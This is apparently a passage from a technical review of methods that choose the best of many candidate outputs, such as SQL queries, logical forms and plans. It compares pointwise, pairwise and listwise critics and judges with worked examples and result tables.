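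A knockout tournament needs only n − 1 matches to choose among n candidates. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, ran one with five prompted judges per match, each comparing the two candidates on a different aspect, such as logical soundness. When a correct solution met a wrong one, the majority of judges picked the correct one in 78% to 92% of matches, depending on the task and generator. A lone correct candidate among eight has to win three matches in a row. Assuming the matches are independent, it would win all three only 48% to 79% of the time.

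The draw matters less when a pool has more than one correct candidate, as most do, but it can still affect accuracy as much as the choice of method does. On HMMT, a set of 93 competition problems, accuracy with solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranged from 36.6% to 40.9% across five random draws. The same judges reached 36.6% when they approved or rejected each solution separately.

On other tasks the advantage of comparison was clearer. With GPT-5.2 as the generator, comparing pairs of solutions instead of approving each separately raised accuracy from 78.0% to 82.7% on AIME (another mathematics competition) and from 62.0% to 70.0% on completing chess moves legally. Comparing pairs used up to about four times as many input tokens. The wording of the comparison was at least as important. When Guan and Du dropped the five aspects and simply asked five times which solution was better, accuracy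 fell to 69.3% on AIME and 61.7% on chess, lower than with separate approval.

### The order of presentation

The order in which a critic reads two candidates can affect its verdict. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) measured an average advantage of 8.6 percentage points for the answer placed first, and up to 25 points for some systems. That test compared whole AI systems with a fixed baseline, but its prompts have the same form as those for choosing between candidates.

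The bias can favour either position. In Guan and Du's experiments on HMMT, GPT-5-mini chose the first solution in 35% of comparisons between solutions by GPT-5.2, but in 68% of comparisons between solutions by a small Qwen model. The judge and the problems were the same, so no fixed correction would have worked for both generators. Guan and Du therefore had the judge compare every pair in both orders, and picked a solution at random if the two verdicts disagreed.

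Training can make a pairwise critic's verdicts less dependent on the order in which it sees the candidates. Han and colleagues trained a critic by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for picking the correct query and 1.5 for picking it in both orders. The extra half point raised the share of pairs with consistent verdicts from 45.6% to 57.5%. In a separate test with another generator's candidates, it raised final-answer accuracy from 70.79% to 71.45%.

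A listwise critic can replace many comparisons with one call, but a longer list has more possible orders, and the order can affect the ranking. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) proposes measuring this effect by shuffling the list many times and recording how often candidate *a* ranks above candidate *b* for each combination of positions, such as *a* near the top and *b* near the bottom. The pair's instability is the highest rate minus the lowest. If the highest is 90% and the lowest is 40%, the instability is 0.5.

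In *Replacing Training with Memory*, Jeong, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave an untrained listwise judge each set of eight SQL queries in two different orders. The judge picked the same query both times in 19% of cases, compared with about 13% expected from random picks. The 19% figure overstates the judge's inconsistency, because the eight queries returned only about two distinct results on average, so many of the changes must have been between queries that returned the same result.

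### R³-SQL step by step

Han and colleagues' system, R³-SQL, combines pointwise scores, pairwise comparisons and group sizes. It works as follows:

1. The generator writes 32 queries, and the system runs them on the database.
2. A separately trained model reads the question, the queries and their results, and decides whether at least one query looks right. If none does, the system discards the pool, samples 1,024 new queries, and keeps the 32 that the pointwise critic scores highest.
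3. The system groups the queries that return the same result.
4. For every two groups, the pairwise critic compares each query in one with each query in the other. A group's share is the fraction of these comparisons that it wins.
5. A group earns a point against each rival from which it takes a share of at least 5%.
6. The system ranks the groups by points. It breaks ties by multiplying the size of the group by 1/k, where k is the best pointwise rank of any query in the group.
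7. The top two groups meet once more. The leader stays in front only if it won more than half of the comparisons between them. The system returns the winning group's best query by pointwise score.

The 5% threshold in step 5 discards fairly large margins as well as small ones. If one group wins 80% of the comparisons and the other wins 20%, both earn the point. Only a nearly unanimous result separates them, which protects the ranking from the noise of comparing two wrong queries.

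Suppose the system has six queries for the chlorine question, with scores made up for this example. Three count atoms and return 201, two return the correct answer, 71, and one lists the molecules instead of counting them.

| Result | Queries | Pointwise ranks | Size × 1/k | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 (wrong) | 3 | 1, 3, 5 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 |
| 71 (correct) | 2 | 2, 4 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | 2 |
| List of molecules (wrong) | 1 | 6 | 1 × 1/6 = 0.17 | 0 |

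A vote and the pointwise critic would both return 201. Suppose the group for 71, the correct result, wins five of its six comparisons with the group for 201. Its share is 83% and the share for 201 is 17%, so both groups earn a point. Both also win every comparison with the list of molecules, so they tie on two points. The tie-break puts 201 first, by 3 to 1. In the last step, however, 71 replaces 201 because 201 won only one of their six comparisons, and the system returns the correct query that the pointwise critic ranked second.

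If the correct queries had won all six comparisons, 201 would have lost a point and 71 would have led from the start. The system makes 11 comparisons in total, and would have made 15 if it had ignored the groups.

### Ranking and resampling

Han and colleagues compared this procedure with earlier systems' selection methods on BIRD's 1,534 development questions. All the methods used the same generator's candidates and the same trained critics.

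| Selection method | Accuracy (%) | Pointwise calls per question | Pairwise calls per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest result group | 71.58 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Pointwise | 73.14 | 32 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Pairwise | 73.34 | 0 | 138 | 1.68 |
| R³-SQL | 75.03 | 32 | 107 | 1.56 |

Pairwise selection answered only three more questions correctly than pointwise selection and took more than six times as long. R³-SQL answered another 26 correctly, a lead of 1.69 percentage points over pairwise selection, but it was the only method that could replace the candidate pool by resampling. Without resampling it scored 74.25%, so the ranking procedure accounted for 0.91 points of the lead and resampling for 0.78.

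Both parts are small compared with the variation between runs. In a test with four separately sampled sets of candidates, R³-SQL's lowest score was 73.99%, about a point below the headline figure. That was still higher than the best run of every other method in the test, so the combined gain looks real, though how much each part contributes is less certain.

Resampling raised oracle accuracy from 81.23% to 84.62%, but final accuracy rose by less than a quarter as much. Resampling helped when the system could keep the best 32 of 1,024 candidates. Adding the new candidates to the old pool lowered accuracy to 73.92%, and replacing the pool with only 32 fresh samples gave 74.05%.

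Resampling was often unnecessary. The system resampled for 37% of questions, but fewer than 19% of the original pools lacked a correct query, so at least about half of the discarded pools contained one. Han and colleagues report that 93% of the decisions to resample were right, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The times in the table also seem to cover only the ranking calls listed there, not generating and scoring 1,024 extra queries.

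The pointwise critic helped less on unfamiliar databases. Removing it lowered accuracy on BIRD from 75.03% to 74.19%, but raised average accuracy on two benchmarks of medical and scientific databases from 56.56% to 57.13%. Han and colleagues think this is because the pointwise critic was fine-tuned only on BIRD, while the pairwise critic started from a model trained on a much wider range of data. The result is better evidence about the effect of training data than about the two forms of scoring.

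### Reading the whole pool at once

A pairwise or listwise critic returns a preference among candidates. The critic in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reads every candidate but gives each one its own probability of being correct. Its input is the generator's hidden states, the lists of numbers a language model computes internally for each token. It uses only the hidden states from the tokens of each final answer and passes them through a single additional network layer.

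In this layer, each answer can use information from all the others. Some connections link only equivalent answers, so the critic can process those answers separately. The critic also receives the share of candidates that agree with each answer. It computes an unbounded number z for each answer, averages z over equivalent answers, and converts the average into a probability. If three equivalent answers have z values of 2, 1 and 0, the average is 1 and all three get a probability of 73%.

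Averaging keeps large groups from winning just because they are large. Adding the scores, as weighted voting does, can bury a correct answer that appears only once. Kim and colleagues show a problem with 16 candidates where a simple pointwise critic gave its highest score to the only correct one, and weighted voting then pushed that answer down because it had a single vote. (Averaging does not always work either. When Han and colleagues ranked result groups by the average score of their pointwise critic, accuracy fell to 71.90%. That critic had learned to score queries separately, whereas Kim and colleagues' critic trained with the averaging in place.)

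With 64 candidates per problem, the joint critic reached 58.7% on AMC12, a set of 134 competition problems, compared with 55.2% for the best alternative, a process verifier with seven billion parameters. The difference is about five problems, though both figures are averages over five training runs. To check that the gain came from seeing the other candidates, Kim and colleagues trained the same network on one candidate at a time. That version estimated correctness no better than a much simpler pointwise critic. The benefit of scoring candidates jointly was clear and consistent only with 16 or more candidates.

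The joint critic can also remain accurate despite mistakes about which answers are equivalent. Kim and colleagues replaced their equivalence checker with a random one and retrained the critic. On Omni-MATH, a harder set of problems, the critic's accuracy fell from 34.8% to 33.6%, while that of weighted voting fell from 32.1% to 24.6%.

GenSelect, a listwise method, prompts a language model to choose among the full solutions. In a comparison with 16 candidates, it scored 35.6% on AIME problems, while the joint critic scored 46.2%. GenSelect took about 130 seconds to make a choice, and the joint critic took 0.006 seconds. But the GenSelect judge was the generator itself, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger judge might have done much better. The joint critic also needs access to the generator's hidden states, which companies selling models through an online service usually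 do not provide.

### Listwise choice without training

Jeong and colleagues tried to get the benefits of listwise selection without training a listwise critic. They used a language model to write a short structured note for each training question, based on the question, the database schema and the correct query. Each note records which column a phrase refers to, which operations the query needs, and what form the answer should take. For a new question, the system retrieves the notes for the most similar training questions and adds them to the judge's prompt.

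One BIRD question asks which of two people's posts are more popular. One candidate query returned a person's name, another returned the title of a post, and a third returned a name and a view count. A retrieved note for the question "Which reviewer...?" specified that the answer should be only a name. The judge moved the query that returned only the name from 18th place to first.

The system first orders the list so that queries from the largest result groups are at the top. The judge then reranks the list from the bottom up, in overlapping windows of at most eight queries. To reduce order effects, the system shuffles the queries within each group, repeats the ranking, and averages the ranks. If the top two are too close, a pointwise critic decides between them.

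Jeong and colleagues tested this on BIRD with 32 candidates from each of two generators, one with 32 billion parameters and one with seven billion. The pointwise critic was trained, but the pairwise and listwise judges were not.

| Selection method | Accuracy, larger generator (%) | Accuracy, smaller generator (%) | Calls per question, smaller generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.93 | 69.95 | 0 |
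| Pointwise | 71.71 | 70.47 | 32 |
| Pairwise | 71.06 | 68.12 | 185 |
| R³-SQL's ranking, untrained pairwise judge | 71.97 | 69.56 | 217 |
| Listwise with notes | 72.75 | 72.10 | 6 |
| Full method | 73.08 | 72.62 | 24 |

With the smaller generator, the untrained pairwise judge made 185 comparisons per question and did worse than a vote. It also scored slightly below the generator's greedy answer, which was correct 68.19% of the time. Comparing candidates directly therefore doesn't guarantee a better choice if the judge is poor at it, although a trained pairwise critic had beaten the vote by almost two points in Han and colleagues' experiment.

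Across both generators and pools of eight and 32 candidates, the full method beat the untrained version of R³-SQL by an average of 2.02 points. The original R³-SQL is a harder comparison because its pairwise critic is trained. With a third generator, Jeong and colleagues scored 71.90%, compared with R³-SQL's published 71.84%, a difference of one question. The full method also has a trained part, a pointwise critic that breaks ties. With eight candidates from the larger generator, it scored 72.62% with that critic and 72.23% without a tie-breaker.

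The notes account for only part of the gain. With eight candidates, removing them lowered accuracy by an average of 0.55 points, and removing the repeated rankings, along with the tie-break that depends on them, lowered it by 0.32. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, a model specialised in programming, served as the listwise judge, the notes added only 0.33 points with one generator and 0.39 with the other, or five and six questions out of 1,534.

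## Errors that critics correct

Inan and colleagues found that their critic corrected four kinds of error on the OVERNIGHT questions, and they give one example of each. The table gives the queries in English, slightly shortened.

| Error | Question | Generator's first choice | Critic's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong comparison | Meetings after January 2 or after January 3 | Date is at least January 2 or January 3 | Date is larger than January 2 or January 3 |
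| Phrase in the wrong position | What article citing *Multivariate Data Analysis* was in *Annals of Statistics*? | Articles there that *Multivariate Data Analysis* cites | Articles there that cite *Multivariate Data Analysis* |
| Similar attributes confused | Recipes with a preparation time equal to or greater than rice pudding | Preparation time is at least the cooking time of rice pudding | Preparation time is at least the preparation time of rice pudding |
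| Wrong attribute | Housing that is cheaper than 123 Sesame Street | Size is smaller than that of 123 Sesame Street | Monthly rent is smaller than that of 123 Sesame Street |

The meetings query wrongly includes January 2 itself, and the article query reverses who cites whom. In the recipe question, "greater than rice pudding" is short for "greater than the preparation time of rice pudding", but the generator used the cooking time.

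All four wrong queries are well formed and return the right type of result, such as meetings or recipes, so a check for broken queries would miss them. Inan and colleagues point out that an earlier reranker, which predicted the type of answer a question calls for, would miss them too.

The examples show that the critic can correct such errors, but Inan and colleagues don't count the corrections of each kind, so correcting wrong comparisons might account for most of the gain or very little of it. The same critic also replaced some correct comparisons with wrong ones.

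### Why the critic might do better

Inan and colleagues argue that the critic can correct these errors because it reads the finished query, while the generator commits to one token at a time. When the generator chooses between "at least" and "larger than", it has read the whole question but hasn't yet written the rest of the query. Beam search may keep both versions, but it still ranks them by the probabilities the generator assigned as it wrote each token.

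This is plausible, but they did not test it. A direct test would compare their critic with one that had the same size and training but read each candidate only from left to right.

The explanation also fits some examples better than others. The generator had already processed "cheaper" when it selected size instead of rent, and it's hard to see how the rest of the query would have helped. That error looks more like a mistake about word meaning. The critic may have corrected it because it used BERT, which had been trained on a large amount of English text. The generator also used BERT, but its decoder, which writes the logical form, was a small two-layer network.

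### Rewriting the candidates in English

An experiment on the wording of the candidates gives some support to this second explanation. The generator alone scored 82.15% on OVERNIGHT, averaged over the eight domains. Inan and colleagues then used the critic with three versions of the logical forms:

| What the critic read | Example of the change | Best accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
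| Raw logical form | None | 82.81 | 0.66 |
| Plain names for entities | "num_assists" becomes "number of assists" | 83.16 | 1.01 |
| Sentence from a template | "arg max(type.player, numRebounds)" becomes "player that has the largest number of rebounds" | 83.71 | 1.56 |

The critic's input included the whole candidate in all three cases, but the gain was more than twice as large with sentences as with raw forms. Much of the benefit therefore seems to depend on giving the critic words it has already been trained on.

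Filtering may account for part of the difference. The system dropped candidates whose logical forms the template could not turn into sentences, which may have removed some wrong candidates before the critic scored any.

The gain also varied by domain. With the best settings, accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.1% on calendar questions and from 85.6% to 88.0% on recipes, but fell from 89.3% to 89.0% on basketball. Inan and colleagues describe an improvement in every domain, which the basketball result contradicts. The best settings included a rule that sometimes kept the generator's first choice. Without it, average accuracy was 83.5%.

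Templates are not always available. OVERNIGHT came with one, but for ATIS, the flight dataset, Inan and colleagues only replaced the entity names. For GEO, the geography dataset, they used the raw forms, which were already mostly English words.

### How much of the oracle gap critics close

The OVERNIGHT results can't be expressed as a share of the oracle gap because Inan and colleagues reported that dataset's oracle accuracy for a different parser. For ATIS and GEO, they reported all the necessary figures for the same parser. Kelkar and colleagues did so for both of their parsers on Spider. *GradeSQL*, an earlier report by Tritto, Farano and colleagues (2025) on their outcome verifier for SQL, gives results for Spider as well as BIRD.

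| Critic | Generator and dataset | First choice (%) | With critic (%) | Oracle (%) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inan and colleagues | Shaw and colleagues' parser, ATIS | 89.7 | 91.5 | 93.3 | 50% |
| Inan and colleagues | Shaw and colleagues' parser, GEO | 92.5 | 93.2 | 95.3 | 25% |
| Kelkar and colleagues | GNN, Spider development set | 51.3 | 57.9 | 62.3 | 60% |
| Kelkar and colleagues | EditSQL, Spider development set | 57.6 | 58.5 | 78.7 | 4% |
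| Tritto and colleagues | OmniSQL, BIRD development set | 63.89 | 68.90 | 80.57 | 30% |
| Tritto and colleagues | OmniSQL, Spider test set | 84.02 | 87.47 | 93.29 | 37% |

For ATIS, the share is (91.5 − 89.7) / (93.3 − 89.7) = 1.8 / 3.6, or 50%. These shares are net, since each correct answer the critic overrides cancels one error it corrects.

The ATIS and GEO figures are based on very few questions. On ATIS, which has 448 test questions, the critic gained eight of a possible 16, and on GEO it gained two of a possible eight. Both results also depended on rules that sometimes stopped the critic from overriding the generator. When the critic always decided, it gained four questions on ATIS and none on GEO.

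### Why EditSQL gained so little

EditSQL had far more to gain from reranking than GNN. Its first choice was wrong for about 438 of the 1,034 development questions, and its pools contained a correct query for about 218 of those, but the critic's net gain was only about nine questions. GNN made about 114 errors that were recoverable in this way, and its critic's net gain was about 68 questions.

Kelkar and colleagues blame the smaller training beams, which gave EditSQL's critic at most a quarter as many candidates per question to learn from. Later results give some reason to doubt that quantity alone was the problem. Tritto and colleagues cut their BIRD training set from 82,640 candidates to 30,686, keeping equal numbers of correct and wrong ones. Accuracy changed by less than a point for each of the seven models they trained as critics. But those models were much stronger than Kelkar and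 colleagues' BERT and may have needed less training data.

A breakdown by difficulty shows where the two critics differed. Spider rates a question as harder when its query needs more keywords, subqueries and columns. (GNN's overall accuracy in this breakdown is 50.7% instead of 51.3%.)

| Difficulty | GNN alone (%) | GNN with critic (%) | EditSQL alone (%) | EditSQL with critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
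| Easy | 70.4 | 81.6 | 78.0 | 81.6 |
| Medium | 54.1 | 62.5 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| Hard | 35.6 | 39.1 | 45.4 | 47.1 |
| Extra hard | 28.2 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 33.5 |

Both parsers reached 81.6% on easy questions, so EditSQL gained less there partly because it started higher. Its higher starting score doesn't explain the results on medium questions, where the critic lifted GNN above EditSQL but slightly lowered EditSQL's score. EditSQL probably didn't lack correct candidates, since its oracle accuracy was much higher overall. Its wrong candidates may have been harder to tell from correct ones. Kelkar and colleagues got the best result by letting this critic promote a candidate only when that candidate's score was far ahead, which suggests that many of the critic's preferences were unreliable.

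They also noticed that easy queries tend to resemble the question, while harder ones contain joins and subqueries that depend on how the database is organised. A join combines two tables, and the question often has no word that corresponds to it. A critic that works mainly by matching words would therefore help most with easy queries.

### Checking the query plan and the names

Two rerankers from 2022 targeted particular parts of a SQL query. In *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems*, Zeng, Parthasarathi and Hakkani-Tur reranked the ten best queries for each question from PICARD, which blocks most grammatical errors while a language model writes SQL.

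One reranker uses a trained model to predict a query plan, meaning which of eight SQL clauses the query should contain, from the question and the database schema. The system then favours candidates that match the plan. The model never reads the candidates, and it learned only from questions and their correct queries.

One question asks for the average life expectancy and total population of each continent where the average life expectancy is below 72. PICARD's top-ranked query excluded countries with a life expectancy of 72 or above and then averaged the rest. The query that ranked higher under the plan averaged all the countries in each continent first, then kept the continents with an average below 72. In SQL, the correction replaces a WHERE clause, which filters individual rows, with a HAVING clause, which filters groups.

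The other method, schema linking, uses hand-written rules instead of a trained model to compare the names and values in the WHERE clause with the question and the database. In one example, the first choice searched for "JetBlue Airways" in the abbreviation column, and the corrected query searched the airline column. In another, the first choice misspelled the district of Gelderland as "Geeland". Zeng and colleagues describe this method as both a post-processor and a reranker, so some of its corrections may be edits to a query rather than choices from the list.

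The largest gains came with T5-Large, the middle-sized of their three generators:

| Method | Exact match (%) | Same result when run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 75.1 | 79.4 |
| Query plan | 75.8 | 79.9 |
| Schema linking | 75.4 | 81.3 |
| Both | 76.1 | 81.9 |
| Best of the ten candidates | 82.8 | 87.1 |

Together, the two methods closed 13% of the gap in exact matches and 32% of the gap in results. Exact match compares the parts of a query but ignores values such as "Gelderland", which helps explain why schema linking improved it so little.

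Converting the second column to numbers of questions shows how the net gain varied with difficulty:

| Difficulty | Questions | Recoverable errors | Net gain | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 248 | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Medium | 446 | 35 | 14 | 40% |
| Hard | 174 | 14 | 4 | 29% |
| Extra hard | 166 | 21 | 1 | 5% |

The extra hard questions gained least by this measure, even though they had the second-largest number of recoverable errors and Zeng and colleagues describe the gains as larger on harder questions. Kelkar and colleagues' critics had the same weakness on extra hard questions. A plan can correctly predict a WHERE clause without specifying which column or value belongs in it, and a complicated query has more columns and values that can be wrong.

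The plan model predicted most clauses accurately. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its predictions that are right, was at least 0.95 for six of the eight clauses. It was weaker on EXCEPT (0.73) and UNION (0.62), perhaps because the training set had few examples of them. These scores don't measure how many wrong clauses the reranker corrected.

Zeng and colleagues also tried a stricter grammar check, but it corrected no errors. The first choice was invalid for 23 questions, and the candidate lists for those questions contained no better query. The errors that reranking could correct were in queries that ran but had the wrong meaning.

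Some of the remaining gap may come from scoring errors. About 4.4% of the predicted queries returned the right result despite having the wrong meaning, and a longer list gives more chances for this to happen. Reference queries can also be wrong. For a question about airlines with at least 10 flights, the reference query selected airlines with more than 10, so a critic that chose the correct comparison could lose a point.

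### Which clauses and columns newer critics handle well

Studies of newer SQL critics report more about the difficulty of the questions than about which clauses the critics correct. On BIRD, Tritto and colleagues' critic beat a majority vote by 1.3 percentage points on simple questions, 3.2 on moderate ones and 2.1 on challenging ones. This differs from the earlier pattern, in which easy questions gained most. The two results are not fully comparable, because the majority vote may already have corrected many of the errors on simple questions.

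Another of their critics scored 63.4% on moderate questions when given the SQL without its results, and 59.5% when given the results without the SQL. The two versions scored almost the same on simple questions. A wrong result can look reasonable, so the error may be visible only in the query. Overall accuracy fell from 68.2% to 67.7% when the results were added to the SQL.

In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) analysed particular SQL features, but with a prompted judge instead of a trained critic. GPT-4o judged one query for each of 800 BIRD questions. The measure was AUROC, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct query above a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 equal to chance.

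| Feature of the reference query | Questions | Generator's accuracy (%) | Judge's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested subquery | 50 | 28.0 | 0.819 |
| Arithmetic, such as ratios | 137 | 27.7 | 0.813 |
| More than one table | 636 | 44.1 | 0.779 |
| ORDER BY (sorting) | 163 | 33.1 | 0.678 |
| DISTINCT (removing duplicates) | 123 | 31.7 | 0.639 |
| GROUP BY (grouping rows) | 69 | 29.0 | 0.609 |

The judge was good at spotting errors in arithmetic, where the generator often failed. It did poorly on grouping, where the generator failed about as often. But these scores come from comparing queries for different questions, and the judge might do better or worse at choosing between two candidates for the same question.

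Richardson also trained critics, which scored higher on databases from their training data (AUROC 0.77 to 0.80) than on new ones (0.66 to 0.67). Training on more databases raised one critic's AUROC on new ones only from 0.659 to 0.682. These critics may have learned which columns usually go with which words in a particular database, which would help them correct wrong columns only in that database.

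There is only weak evidence that reading the schema helps a critic. It lowered the accuracy of Kelkar and colleagues' BERT critic and made almost no difference to a prompted judge in Richardson's tests (0.692 without the schema and 0.688 with it). The pairwise critic in *JudgeSQL* (Bai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reads only the parts of the schema that the two candidates use, which at least leaves out irrelevant tables.

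*SQLCritic* (2025) does break errors down by clause. Its trained critic writes comments on a query so that a generator can correct it. In a sample of 200 cases, the comments were most often wrong for WHERE clauses, with an error rate of 43.75%. Nested conditions and conditions that the question only implied were particularly difficult. The critic also objected too often to JOIN and FROM clauses, which specify the tables, when they were correct. In SQL, all four of the OVERNIGHT corrections would probably involve conditions in a WHERE clause, so critics can correct errors in these clauses even though they often misjudge them.

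Choosing the wrong column remains a common error in recent systems. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) classifies the 117 wrong answers of FLINT, a text-to-SQL system for financial data. All the queries ran, but 71 used the right tables and the wrong columns, 30 had an error in a filter or calculation, and 16 used the wrong tables. A term such as "stock price" can match more than one column, since it might mean the last closing price or an adjusted one. These are the errors left in FLINT's final answers, so they don't show how many a critic could have corrected from a pool of candidates.

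Some of FLINT's column errors only added or omitted a nonessential column. A selector can correct such an error if the pool includes a query with the right columns. Jeong and colleagues' listwise judge did this when it preferred a query that returned only a person's name to one that also returned a view count. Han and colleagues' method, which groups queries by result, would put those two in different groups because the extra column changes the result.

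## Correct answers that critics override

The critic that Inan and colleagues trained on logical forms sometimes replaced a correct query with a wrong one. They give two examples from OVERNIGHT. The queries in the table are shortened and written in plain English.

| Question | Generator's first choice (correct) | Critic's choice (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Friends of people who joined their jobs before 2005 | Start date is at most 2004 | Start date is smaller than 2004 |
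| Who is younger than Alice? | Birthdate is larger than Alice's | Birthdate is smaller than Alice's |

The start dates are years, so "before 2005" means "at most 2004". The critic's query leaves out everyone who started in 2004. In the other question, "larger" is right because a younger person has a later birthdate. The critic's query returns people older than Alice.

Inan and colleagues attribute the first mistake to trivial algebra and the second to common sense, but they don't explain why the critic made them. Surface similarity is a plausible cause. "Before" usually corresponds to "smaller than", and "at most" usually corresponds to phrases like "no later than". A critic that matched the phrases and gave little weight to the numbers would pick "smaller than 2004", although the generator had already moved the year back by one. "Younger" also seems closer to "smaller" than to "larger",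 because a younger person has a smaller age, but the query compares birthdates, and a younger person has a later birthdate. This is an interpretation, and nobody has tested it on this critic.

The same tendency would explain one of the critic's fixes. For meetings "after January 2", the critic replaced "at least January 2" with "larger than January 2". The stricter comparison was right because the query used the same date as the question. If one tendency produced both this fix and the wrong override, training the critic to apply it more firmly would produce more of both.

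Inan and colleagues describe wrong overrides as few but don't count them. In some domains, the critic made more wrong overrides than fixes. With a beam of ten, accuracy on questions about publications fell from 80.7% to 78.9%. The percentages fit a test set of 161 questions, which makes this a net loss of three. Accuracy also fell on basketball (89.3% to 88.7%) and social networks (84.8% to 83.7%), although the average over all eight domains rose by 0.4 points. With a beam of 25, the critic scored 82.6% on publications, better than the generator alone, but a version first trained on paraphrases scored only 80.1%. Differences of a few questions are too small to show which settings keep the critic from lowering accuracy.

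### How a good critic can lower accuracy

Because right answers usually outnumber recoverable errors, a critic can be right most of the time and still lower accuracy. Let A be the share of questions where the top prediction is right but the pool also contains a wrong candidate. Let R be the share of questions that are recoverable errors. If the critic fixes a share f of the recoverable errors and wrongly overrides a share w of the correct answers at risk, then

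change in accuracy = R × f − A × w.

The critic breaks even when w = R × f / A, where w is the share of correct answers it overrides, R is the share of all answers that are recoverable errors, f is the fraction of those errors it fixes, and A is the generator's accuracy. If A is 80%, R is 10% and f is 50%, the break-even rate is 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.80, or 6.25%. Overriding 5% of the correct answers would then raise accuracy by one percentage point, and overriding 10% would lower it by three.

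Equivalently, a critic improves accuracy only if it is right more often than the generator's top prediction on the questions where the choice of candidate matters. With these values of A and R, there are 90 such questions out of 100, and the generator is right on 80 of them, or 89%. A critic that picked a correct candidate on 85% of them, whichever candidate the generator had put first, would fix 8.5 errors and wrongly override 12 correct answers, lowering accuracy by 3.5 points. The critic's accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of correct and wrong candidates doesn't show whether it meets this condition.

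### A judge that overrode correct majority votes

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, counted fixes and wrong overrides, and found that the wrong overrides clearly outnumbered the fixes. They used DisasterBench, a benchmark in which a language model plans how to connect specialised tools for disaster response, such as flood mapping and damage assessment. One task is to generate a high-resolution image, then run separate analyses on it to identify objects and find landslides. A common wrong plan gives the landslide tool the output of the object analysis instead of the image. This plan is well formed, so it passes a structural check. A plan counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference plan.

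Each of the 183 test tasks had nine candidate pools, three from GPT-4o-mini and three from each of two separate runs of Qwen3.5-9B. In each run, one pool came from plain sampling, one from a procedure called tree search that in practice sampled complete plans with a different prompt, and one from a search that combined several operations, such as rephrasing the task and revising a plan. The top prediction in each pool was the plan with the most votes, which was correct in 1,141 of the 1,647 pools.

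Chen and colleagues then replaced the vote with a prompted GPT-4o judge that had no training in choosing between plans. In the 1,105 cases with at least two distinct valid plans, the judge was given the task, the specifications of the relevant tools, and up to three of the plans with the most votes, in shuffled order and without their vote counts.

| Generator | Source of the pool | Vote correct (of 183) | Judge correct | Fixes | Wrong overrides |
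|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Plain sampling | 121 | 123 | 11 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Nominal tree search | 131 | 113 | 3 | 21 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Several operations | 123 | 108 | 12 | 27 |
| Qwen, run 1 | Plain sampling | 129 | 116 | 9 | 22 |
| Qwen, run 1 | Nominal tree search | 132 | 117 | 11 | 26 |
| Qwen, run 1 | Several operations | 122 | 121 | 12 | 13 |
| Qwen, run 2 | Plain sampling | 128 | 118 | 13 | 23 |
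| Qwen, run 2 | Nominal tree search | 133 | 122 | 8 | 19 |
| Qwen, run 2 | Several operations | 122 | 118 | 11 | 15 |
| All pools | | 1,141 | 1,056 | 90 | 175 |

Accuracy fell in eight of the nine pools, and four of the drops were statistically significant. All nine pools cover the same 183 tasks, so the 1,647 trials are not independent.

In 181 cases, the vote was wrong but the three plans the judge could read included a correct one. The judge picked a correct plan in 90 of these cases (50%), more than the 66 or so expected from random picks. But in the 638 cases where the vote was right and the judge had an alternative, it overrode the vote 175 times (27%). To break even with its 90 fixes, it could have overridden only 14% of these correct votes, about half as many as it did. Across all 819 cases where a correct plan was available, the judge chose one 68% of the time and the vote 78%.

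The judge's choice had more steps than the majority's plan in 52.6% of the wrong overrides, compared with 27.8% of the fixes. Chen and colleagues suggest that future selectors should avoid an unsupported preference for longer plans. That would help, but even without the changes that added steps, the judge would have made more wrong overrides (about 83) than fixes (about 65). Restricting the judge to promoting the plan with the second-most votes would have left about 76 fixes and 113 wrong overrides.

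In another test, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to eight distinct plans per task, again without vote counts. It chose correctly in 1,041 cases, 100 fewer than the vote. They suspect that hiding the votes removed useful information. The judge with the tool specifications did only slightly better, so knowing what the tools do recovered little of that loss, at least for this model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and they did not test a trained critic, which they say might recover more of the missed correct plans.

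### Why limiting the judge to close votes did not help

If the judge does most of its damage when the vote is clear, an obvious remedy is to consult it only when the vote is close. Chen and colleagues measured closeness by the margin

m = (v₁ − v₂) / V,

where v₁ and v₂ are the votes for the two leading plans and V is the total number of valid votes. If 20 of 32 votes go to one plan and eight to the next, the margin is 12 / 32, or 0.375.

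| Margin | Cases where the vote was right | Wrong overrides | Share overridden (%) | Fixes | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 51 | 22 | 43.1 | 21 | −1 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 39 | 9 | 23.1 | 16 | +7 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 60 | 18 | 30.0 | 15 | −3 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 94 | 28 | 29.8 | 20 | −8 |
| 0.5 and above | 394 | 98 | 24.9 | 18 | −80 |

Almost the whole net loss came from the cases with the widest margins. The judge overrode about a quarter of the correct votes in these cases, similar to its rate elsewhere, but there were far more correct votes to override and few errors to fix.

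Keeping the vote's answer whenever its margin exceeded a limit removed most of the harm but produced no reliable gain. The best limit, 0.15, gave 31 fixes and 27 wrong overrides, a net gain of four cases out of 1,647, which could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues also chose that limit by trying several on the same tasks they used for the final score. When they chose the limit on two of the three generator runs and tested it on the third, rotating through all three, the judge made 38 fixes and 39 wrong overrides. Measuring the margin as a difference in votes instead of a share gave a net loss of two cases.

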